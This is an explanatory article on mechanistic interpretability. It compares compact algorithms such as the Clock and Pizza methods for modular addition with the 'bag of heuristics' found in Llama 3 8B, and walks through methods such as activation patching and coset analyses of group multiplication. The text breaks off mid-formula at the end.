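# One algorithm or many heuristics: how small networks and language models compute, and what this means for interpretability methods

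## What does it mean for a network to run one algorithm or many heuristics?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, based on the numbers inside the network as well as its behaviour. Its findings about arithmetic look very different from one network to another. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described a small network for addition modulo 113, in which counting starts again from 0 after 112, in terms of sines and cosines at five frequencies. For ordinary addition alone, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) listed 3,200 important neurons in Llama 3 8B, a general language model that Meta released in 2024.

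The sines and cosines amount to an algorithm, which here means a short procedure that uses the same steps to get the right answer for every input of a task. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism they found a "bag of heuristics". A heuristic is a partial rule that responds to some inputs and raises the scores of a set of plausible answers. In a bag of heuristics, the network adds up the scores from many such rules, in no particular order, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

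### The parts of a transformer

Both networks are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, the units of text it processes. Llama 3 8B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the prompt "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long. Other strings can take several tokens each. For example, "Colosseum" takes four in a larger model of the same family (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

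Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the layers of the network then revise the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Layers change it only by adding to it, so the final vector at a position is a plain sum:

final vector = token's initial vector + everything the attention heads wrote + everything the MLP layers wrote

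Attention heads move information between positions. Each head reads from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current vector. In "226 − 68 =", a few heads carry information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the equals sign, where the model has to produce the answer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, and each contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the current vector. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by that activation and adds the result to the current vector. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B has a high activation on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector makes the number tokens in that range more likely.

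After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The conversion to logits is linear apart from a rescaling step, so the logit of "158" is also a sum, with a term for each head and each neuron. This makes the description of components as voting nearly literal. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats this additive view as central to the field. The view applies to every transformer, including the small one that adds modulo 113, so finding that many components each push the answer a little does not by itself show that a network lacks an algorithm.

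A forward pass is one run from input tokens to logits, and it produces one token. A longer reply takes many passes, each with the latest token appended to the input. A model that writes out its working can therefore store an intermediate result, such as a carried digit, in the text and read it back in a later pass. Most of the evidence on algorithms and heuristics excludes such written working. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems whose answer is a single token, so that the whole calculation had to happen in one pass. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) likewise examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with no written steps. Such results are weak evidence of how well a model can calculate when it reasons at length in text.

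### Finding a mechanism inside a network

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together carry out a task. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component matters in this example, though Heimersheim and Nanda add that real circuits are typically much messier.

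Ablation tests such a claim by removing a component's contribution. A researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero and checks whether "Prize" is still the top prediction. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for the network.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with its saved value. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching barely changes components that track only the language or the topic, whereas ablation would disturb them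 too.

The result of a patch depends on its direction. If a researcher copies activations from a run on random words into the run on "Nobel Peace", overwriting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so both are necessary. Copying from "Nobel Peace" into random words restores "Prize" only at the neuron, because the head's output isn't enough without "Peace". The pattern reverses when either of two components can produce the completion alone, since disrupting one changes nothing while the other still works. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which backup components compensated for about 70% of a lost effect. A mechanism with many overlapping parts can therefore look unimportant when a researcher tests one part at a time.

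A linear probe tests whether information about a property is present at a given layer of the network. The researcher trains a simple classifier on the vectors x at that layer. The classifier computes a score w·x + b and reports the property as present if the score is positive. As *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) explains, this measures how well a flat boundary separates the cases at that layer, and leaves the network unchanged. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe its use on Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello without receiving a picture of the board. Researchers trained one probe for each of the 64 squares, and the probes could tell almost perfectly whether a square was empty, held a disc of the player to move or held an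 opponent's disc. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The researchers then altered the network's internal record of a disc, and the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Neurons are sometimes a poor unit of analysis, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the MLP layers that rebuilds their output from a very large set of sparse features. Only around a hundred features are active at each token, and many match a concept a person can name. An attribution graph then maps how the active features influence each other and the output for a single prompt. For a prompt that introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their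 first letters, and from there to the output "DAG". The substitute is an approximation, and in an 18-layer test model it gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for each prompt they study so that the outputs match exactly, but the intermediate steps may still differ from the original's. The graph also treats each attention head's attention pattern as fixed and doesn't explain how it was computed.

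### Three ways to fill in an addition table

An addition table with the numbers 0 to 99 along each side has 10,000 cells. A network that memorises the table stores each sum as a separate fact, such as 68 + 84 = 152. A network that runs the school algorithm uses the same steps for every cell. For 68 + 84, it adds 8 and 4 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the 1, and adds 6, 8 and 1 to get 15.

Heuristics get to 152 by elimination. Both numbers are even, so the sum is even. Their sizes suggest a sum from about 145 to 155. Both are multiples of 4, so the sum is too. Dividing 68 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2 and dividing 84 by 3 leaves none, so the sum must also leave a remainder of 2. If each rule gives one vote to every number that satisfies it, some of the candidates score as follows.

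| Candidate | Even | 145 to 155 | Multiple of 4 | Remainder 2 after dividing by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 146 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 148 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 150 | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| 152 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 164 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |

No single rule picks out 152, yet it is the only number with all four votes.

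The three methods differ in how well they work on inputs that were missing from training. If a memorising network has seen only part of the table, its answers for the rest are no better than guesses. Heuristics and algorithms both extend to new cells. A rule about even numbers, for example, covers pairs that never came up in training. High accuracy on unseen sums is therefore evidence against pure memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the network uses heuristics or an algorithm.

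Errors are more informative. If the size rule fails to respond to 68 + 84, then 140 and 164 tie with the correct answer, 152, and the network may be wrong by exactly 12. If the remainder rule is weak, 148 comes close to winning. Heuristics should therefore produce plausible wrong answers, mostly when the votes are close. An algorithm carried out correctly makes no mistakes, while one with a faulty step makes systematic ones. For example, an addition algorithm that omits the carry from the units column gives an answer ten too low whenever the units add up to ten or more. If the network has instead memorised a table of answers, an error in one entry is no evidence about the entries around it.

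Nikankin and colleagues contrast the imperfect accuracy of Llama 3 8B with the robustness expected, in theory, of a genuine algorithm. Imperfect accuracy alone is weak evidence against an algorithm, because a network could follow a sound procedure with imprecise numbers and sometimes make mistakes. Looking inside the network gives a stronger test, at least when the task is simple enough. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a tiny network on 1,200 strings of thirty ones and zeros to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of ones. While the network was memorising its training strings, it had large weights on digits throughout the string. By the time it answered correctly on new strings, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk almost to zero.

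There is no sharp boundary between memorised facts, heuristics and algorithms. A heuristic that covers only one case is a memorised fact, and heuristics that are accurate enough can combine into an algorithm. Suppose one rule gives the last digit of a sum exactly and another estimates the sum to within less than five. Neither is enough alone, but together they always determine the answer, because two different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. Anthropic reported a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one path for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. Even in the network for addition modulo 113, each frequency favours several answers to some degree, and only their total singles out the right one.

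Beckmann and Queloz arrange such mechanisms in a hierarchy. The lowest level is the "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Rules based on shallow correlations come above it, and compact procedures that cover a whole class of cases are at the top. They argue that a single language model uses mechanisms from several levels at once, so it is more useful to ask which mechanisms handle a particular task than to assign the whole model to one level.

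### Why researchers study small tasks

Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run the network on all of them. The researcher can also compare what happens inside the network with methods of addition that mathematicians already understand. Pearce and colleagues liken such networks to the fruit flies of neuroscience, because the networks are small enough to map connection by connection and to train by the thousand. For similar reasons, Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 had 96 layers. They hoped that the patterns they found would apply to larger models. Researchers can also test a new interpretability method on a small network whose mechanism is known. The method should recover that mechanism before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

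That last step assumes that mechanisms in language models resemble the ones in the testbed. Nikankin and colleagues considered it unclear whether the algorithms found in toy models extend to large general-purpose ones. If language models contain more mechanisms of the same kind, more work and better tools should be enough to extend the early successes. If their mechanisms differ in kind, a method could pass every test on a compact circuit and still give misleading results on a spread-out one. Ablating the key frequencies of the modular addition network reduces its accuracy to chance, whereas ablating one heuristic out of dozens may not change the answer. Barez and colleagues describe the resulting difficulty of telling whether a computation that contributes to a behaviour is sufficient or is one of several working together.

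The difference would also affect what an explanation can be used for. A formula with five frequencies predicts the small network's output on every pair of numbers, but a list of 3,200 neurons predicts very little until someone condenses it, and the condensed version may leave out the rule that matters for a given sum. Barez and colleagues give safety guarantees for inputs outside the tested range as one of the main reasons to study mechanisms. An algorithm, once understood, covers those inputs too, while each heuristic has its own range and gaps, which someone has to check.

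## How does a small network learn to add on a circle?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability treat modular addition as the standard example of a clean mechanism, largely because of an analysis that Nanda and colleagues published in January 2023. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (30%) and tested it on the rest.

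The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. It reads three tokens (the numbers a and b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. Each number is a separate token, so the input doesn't show that 57 is closer to 58 than to 3. The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but it did badly on unseen pairs until its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and here it depended partly on a penalty on large weights during training.

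### Addition as rotation

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, explain the network's method with a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 and 3 together make 390 degrees, the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Because a full turn returns to the same position, the method needs no extra step to check whether the sum has passed 12. Zhong and colleagues named this the Clock algorithm. Nanda and colleagues had called it Fourier multiplication.

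The simplest way to arrange the numbers on a circle for addition modulo 113 is to put each one 1/113 of a turn after the previous one. The network also uses larger steps. At frequency k, each number is k/113 of a turn after the previous one, so the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and 2π is a full turn. Because 113 is prime, the numbers still land on 113 different points, but in a different order. At frequency 14, for example, the number 8 is right beside 0, because 8 × 14 = 112, which puts it 112/113 of the way around the circle. Frequencies k and 113 − k have the same cosines, so there are 56 distinct frequencies.

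The network starts by turning each number into a position on several such circles. A point on a circle has a cosine and a sine as its coordinates, so the initial vectors for the two numbers contain

cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb)

for a few values of w. A sine or cosine of a number at a fixed frequency is called a Fourier feature. The network doesn't have to calculate these values during a forward pass. It stores one vector for each token, and training only has to put suitable values into that table.

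The attention heads and neurons then produce the coordinates of the combined angle. They follow two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Both identities require products, and most operations in a transformer only add. Attention is an exception. A head takes a weighted average of the vectors at a and b, and the weights themselves depend on a and b. In this network the weight on a is close to 0.5 + g(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), with g a constant and the circle turned by some fixed angle. The weight on b is whatever remains. Suppose the head copies cos(wa) and cos(wb) in these proportions. The result is

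½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + g(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

and expanding the square gives a term in cos(wa)cos(wb), one of the products the identities need. According to Nanda and colleagues, two of the four heads form products like this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two work as a pair that makes the original sines and cosines larger.

The neurons supply the rest of the products. Each neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, and this bend in its response mixes the two numbers in a way that adding alone cannot. The 2023 analysis does not explain how the bends yield the right products. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that it describes the MLP's inputs and outputs but treats the layer itself as a black box.

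To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c from 0 to 112 with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the network's output weights. The score is 1 when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns, and lower for every other candidate. The network calculates this score at each of its frequencies and adds the scores to get the logit of c.

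### Five plus four, modulo seven

A smaller modulus makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Modulo 7, the sum 5 + 4 = 9 becomes 2. At frequency 1 each number is a seventh of a turn, or about 51 degrees, after the previous one. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give the position of the sum:

cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

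sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are the coordinates of the number 2. The seven candidates have the following scores, first at one frequency and then at two.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
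| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 is enough to pick the right answer, but answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, fairly close behind. With frequency 2 added, the correct answer scores 2 and its nearest rivals score 0.40, so the lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60. Frequency 2 would do no better than frequency 1 on its own, but adding it helps because its near misses are 5 and 6 rather than 1 and 3.

Modulo 113, the points on the circle are much closer together. A single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the nearest wrong answers on the circle a score of cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a gap of only about 0.0015. The gap is the same for every frequency, since they all use the same 113 points. To widen it to 10 in the logits, which would make the correct answer about 22,000 times as probable as either of those wrong answers, the network would have to multiply the scores by roughly 6,500.

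Combining several frequencies avoids the need for such large numbers. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with frequencies their network uses. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 away from the correct answer scores 0.998 and one 16 away scores 0.994. Frequency 35 rules out the candidate 8 away with a score of −0.990, but still gives 0.961 to the one 16 away. Frequency 52 gives that candidate a clearly negative score. With equal weight on all five of the network's frequencies, the correct answer scores 5 and the next-highest candidate, 16 away, scores about 2.6. Multiplying the scores by four or five is then enough for a difference of 10. Pearce and colleagues found the same solution in a network for addition modulo 67, which used frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. They explain it as a way to reduce errors without the large weights that training penalises.

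The mechanism meets the definition of an algorithm, even though adding scores from several frequencies resembles a vote among heuristics. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network for addition modulo 23 and describes its individual neurons as noisy voters whose errors cancel. These votes all come from one formula, in which only k and the neuron's position on the circle vary, and the formula applies unchanged to every pair of numbers. Heuristics such as "both numbers are even" have no common formula from which a researcher could work out the next rule.

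### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues inferred the algorithm from the network's weights and activations; they did not design the network to use sines and cosines. They relied mostly on the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 numbers can be rewritten this way, even a random one, so the result is evidence of structure only if it needs few waves. In the table of token vectors, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, whereas a table with no such structure would normally spread over all 56. The later parts of the network used five of the six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

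The output weights gave a more specific test. If the network uses the scoring identity at five frequencies, the neurons' effects on the 113 logits should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The ten patterns reproduced the weights with an error below 0.55% of the weights' overall size. The neurons' activations should also supply the matching quantities, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). In each of the ten directions, the predicted wave accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance across inputs.

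The network outputs 113 logits for each of 12,769 input pairs, more than 1.4 million numbers in total. Nanda and colleagues approximated all of them with a sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with one adjustable coefficient per frequency w. This approximation explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the activation. The neurons also affected the logits almost only at the frequency they responded to. For instance, the output weights of the 44 neurons that responded to frequency 14 contained only the sine and cosine at that frequency. The MLP therefore divides into five groups of neurons that a researcher can study almost separately.

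### Evidence from changing the network

A formula can fit most of the variation inside a network and still miss what determines the answer. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer). A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of 4.73.

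| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions of the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove every frequency except the five from the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten predicted directions from the activations | 5.27 |

Replacing the 433 neurons with formulas increased the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing all the other frequencies from the logits reduced the loss by 70%. Both changes are tiny in absolute terms, because a loss of 0.00000024 already means that the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 99.99998%. Nanda and colleagues likewise disregard the direct path around the MLP because removing it doesn't change the accuracy, even though it almost quadruples the loss. The result in the last row is much more important,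 because without the ten directions the network does worse than one that treats all answers as equally likely.

The 3% figure also doesn't establish that the 79 neurons without a good formula are unimportant, because that test left them unchanged. The test with ten directions keeps only those directions in the activations of all 512 neurons, including these 79. The loss falls by half, which suggests that what the algorithm leaves out is mostly noise.

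Nanda and colleagues found similar results in four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each had three or four key frequencies, mostly different from those of the main network. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered the loss to less than a third of its original value. The particular frequencies thus seem to depend on the random starting weights, while the formula stays the same.

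Nanda and colleagues also trained networks under other conditions. All those trained with a penalty on large weights that learned to handle unseen pairs used some version of the algorithm, but it fitted some better than others. The sum of waves explained 99% of the variance in the logits of one network, trained on 70% of the pairs, but only 64% in another, trained on 80%. The number of frequencies also varied in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), where networks given standard training on addition modulo 31 needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, and those trained with a different learning rule needed 9.3. Only 15 frequencies exist at that modulus, so the description is less compact than it is for the modulo 113 network.

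### What makes the mechanism clean

The case for calling the main network clean depends on both the ablations and the short description, which is one formula at five frequencies. Periodic weights would not justify the word without the ablations. Grouping neurons by frequency makes the mechanism easier to study, but a network could run the same algorithm with the frequencies mixed in every neuron.

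Researchers have also built the mechanism themselves, which is a demanding test of whether they understand it. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit formulas for weights that solve modular addition in a two-layer network. Pearce and colleagues placed the numbers modulo 67 on a circle in advance, then needed only five neurons, with 20 trained parameters, to get every sum right. Neither result shows that a particular trained network uses the Clock. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture can lead to a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

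Whether a mechanism looks simple depends on how a researcher describes it. When a network learns multiplication modulo a prime, the ordinary Fourier transform finds nearly every frequency in its weights, and earlier findings suggested a different, less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that the network is also adding on a circle, and that the spectrum looks untidy because of the order in which the transform lists the numbers. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵, so multiplying 2 by 6 only requires adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When the analysis lists numbers by exponent, the network's token vectors use few frequencies and its neurons form groups, as they do for addition.

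Choosing suitable terms was comparatively easy for modular addition, because the numbers already form a loop. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the network's algorithm completely understandable but notes that Fourier transforms are specific to this task. Nanda and colleagues similarly warned that a single circuit solves modular addition, whereas larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", and they thought larger models would need automated methods. Researchers have since proposed versions of the Clock for ordinary addition in language models, where the same layers also have to handle everything else the model does.

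## How tidy are the small networks on closer inspection?

Zhong and colleagues discovered the Pizza algorithm by comparing two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give the vectors for a and b equal weight. Both networks arranged the numbers on circles and learned to add perfectly. In their description of the Clock algorithm, attention multiplies the coordinates of the two vectors. Fixed attention can only add the vectors, so the second network had to use a different method, the Pizza.

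### Midpoints and slices

The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 4 lies in the direction of 2.5, and the midpoint of 8 and 9 lies in the direction of 8.5. Both pairs add up to 5 modulo 12, and the two directions are opposite. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 5 lie on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name.

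Doubling the angle gives the same answer for both directions along the line, because twice 2.5 is 5 and twice 8.5 is 17, which is also 5 on a clock. Neurons can approximate this step with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. Two neurons can compute an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of the same calculation in their trained network.

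At a frequency where each number is an angle w after the previous one, the midpoint of a and b has the coordinates

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket gives the direction, and the size of the factor in front gives the distance from the centre. That distance carries through to the score of each candidate c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

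On the clock face, the extra factor is 0.97 for 8 and 9 and 0.71 for 1 and 4. It is zero for opposite numbers, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. With 59 evenly spaced points, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor falls to 0.03 for the most distant pairs, which leaves the network very little signal.

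### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues devised two tests. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. If a network uses only the sum of the two vectors, the logit responds the same way to both changes. In a network that multiplies their coordinates, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the responses can differ. The average similarity of the two responses was 99.4% for the network with fixed attention and 33.4% for the one with ordinary attention.

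Distance irrelevance is a test for the Pizza's extra factor. It divides the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b by its spread among all pairs. A score near 0 means that the difference almost determines the logit. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85.

The tests are needed because the Clock formula also fits Pizza networks fairly well. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the network with fixed attention, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in its logits, compared with 99% for the Pizza formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance for an artificial, noise-free Pizza. The sum of waves that Nanda and colleagues fitted to their main network explained 95%, more than it could have explained in a pure Pizza.

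### One circle is not enough

Zhong and colleagues tested what each circle contributes by replacing the token vectors with approximations that kept only some of the circles. The network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, although a footnote gives 99.7% for its three main circles. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every sum right.

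A single circle failed at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The three main circles had frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and each fails for different pairs. For two numbers ten apart, such as 20 and 30, the extra factor is 0.03 at frequency 3, 0.13 at frequency 44 and 0.93 at frequency 17. The circle at frequency 17 therefore supplies most of the answer for these pairs, but for others its factor is small and the other circles have to make up for it. A circle that is wrong for two thirds of the inputs doesn't meet the definition of an algorithm used here, though the three together come much closer to meeting it.

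Each of these circles also had a companion circle at twice its frequency. Doubling the frequency puts numbers that were nearly opposite on the original circle close together, so the companion is strongest where the original is weakest. The companions mattered little and reached only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions helped early in training and that the penalty on large weights later shrank them.

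The method a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with a blend of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned method switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher share. Some networks fell between the two, possibly because some of their circles worked as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

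Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy counted as circular, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including this one. The token vectors of some other networks lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how those networks work. Their criterion for circularity was strict. Each of the four main directions in the token vectors had to be almost a pure wave, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would also have failed.

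### Shuffling five cards

A similar dispute arose over group multiplication, a more general task in which a network receives two elements of a group and must output the result of combining them. A group is a collection of operations that can all be undone, and where doing one after another always amounts to a single operation from the same collection. For example, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group, because one shuffle followed by another is always equivalent to one of the 120. The numbers modulo 113 also form a group under addition.

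*A Toy Model of Universality* proposed one algorithm for all such tasks, based on representation theory. Each element of the group is assigned a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For the number a modulo 113, the matrix is a rotation by the angle wa. Multiplying the rotations for a and b gives the rotation for a + b, by the same identities as in the Clock. To score a candidate c, the network multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. For rotations, this gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score. Each frequency in the Clock corresponds to one possible choice of matrices, and other groups have other choices.

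For the shuffles, the main network used a set of 4 × 4 matrices and a number that is +1 if a shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The two matching patterns explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Networks for seven groups all fit the algorithm, but the matrices they used varied with the random starting weights.

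Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that test whether the two shuffles together move a card from one particular place to another. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place m, and the second moves the card in place n to place 5. If m and n are the same, the two shuffles together move the card from place 1 to place 5. A neuron can test this by assigning the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five places and subtracting the value for n from the value for m. Any result other than 0 rules out the 24 shuffles that move the card from place 1 to place 5. The neuron favours the other 96 when the result is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed does so when it is negative. Tests for all 25 combinations of starting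 and final places leave only one possible shuffle.

The 24 shuffles that such a neuron rules out form a coset, one of the equal-sized classes into which a smaller group divides a larger one. More than 99% of the neurons in Stander and colleagues' networks responded to cosets at least somewhat. In the median network, removing the 24 worst-fitting of the 128 neurons left accuracy at 100%. Stander and colleagues also replaced the neurons' usual response with the absolute value, so that each neuron also reacted to negative results. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the coset account predicts and, they argue, the matrix account does not. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices other than the single numbers +1 and −1.

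Both accounts can be true of the same neuron. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the 4 × 4 matrices are the symmetries of a shape with five corners in four-dimensional space. Each matrix moves corners onto corners, so a neuron that reads one coordinate of a corner's new position can take at most five values, one for each destination. The neuron is therefore constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as the matrix account requires. Both accounts described single neurons correctly but left open how the neurons combine.

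Wu and colleagues supplied a formula for the combination and used it to try to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 trained networks. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but nothing for about half. Many of the networks without a guarantee did not follow the formula exactly. The coset account alone gave no useful guarantee for any network, although this may partly reflect how Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results again seemed to support that account. An explanation can therefore be wrong even if it passes a series of carefully designed interventions.

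### Approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of cosets to modular addition. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 6, and these numbers form a coset. Modulo 67, a prime, the pattern never quite repeats. The neuron instead responds to a run of neighbours on its circle, most strongly to those in the middle. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. In the modulo 113 network, 0, 8 and 16 are such neighbours at frequency 14.

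They compare the network's method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. For example, the numbers with remainder 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists in that range. In the network's approximate version, each frequency raises the scores of a run of neighbours around the correct answer, and the total score is highest for the number that all the runs share.

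This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it uses m frequencies chosen at random for addition modulo n. McCracken and colleagues prove that the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead of 0.1m at modulus 113, and six are enough at modulus 1,130. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus n, and so did the number that McCracken and colleagues counted in trained networks. The exception was networks with one hidden layer and no trainable token vectors, which learned every available frequency, about n/2 of them. McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

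The account covers both the Clock and the Pizza because it leaves out how a network computes each frequency's scores. McCracken and colleagues liken the account to a standard search procedure that programmers can write in several ways. That detail matters for predicting errors, because a Pizza with a single circle fails on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, while a Clock does not.

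### The shape of the representations

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are much the same even in their details. In all the designs they studied, the input to most first-layer neurons is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

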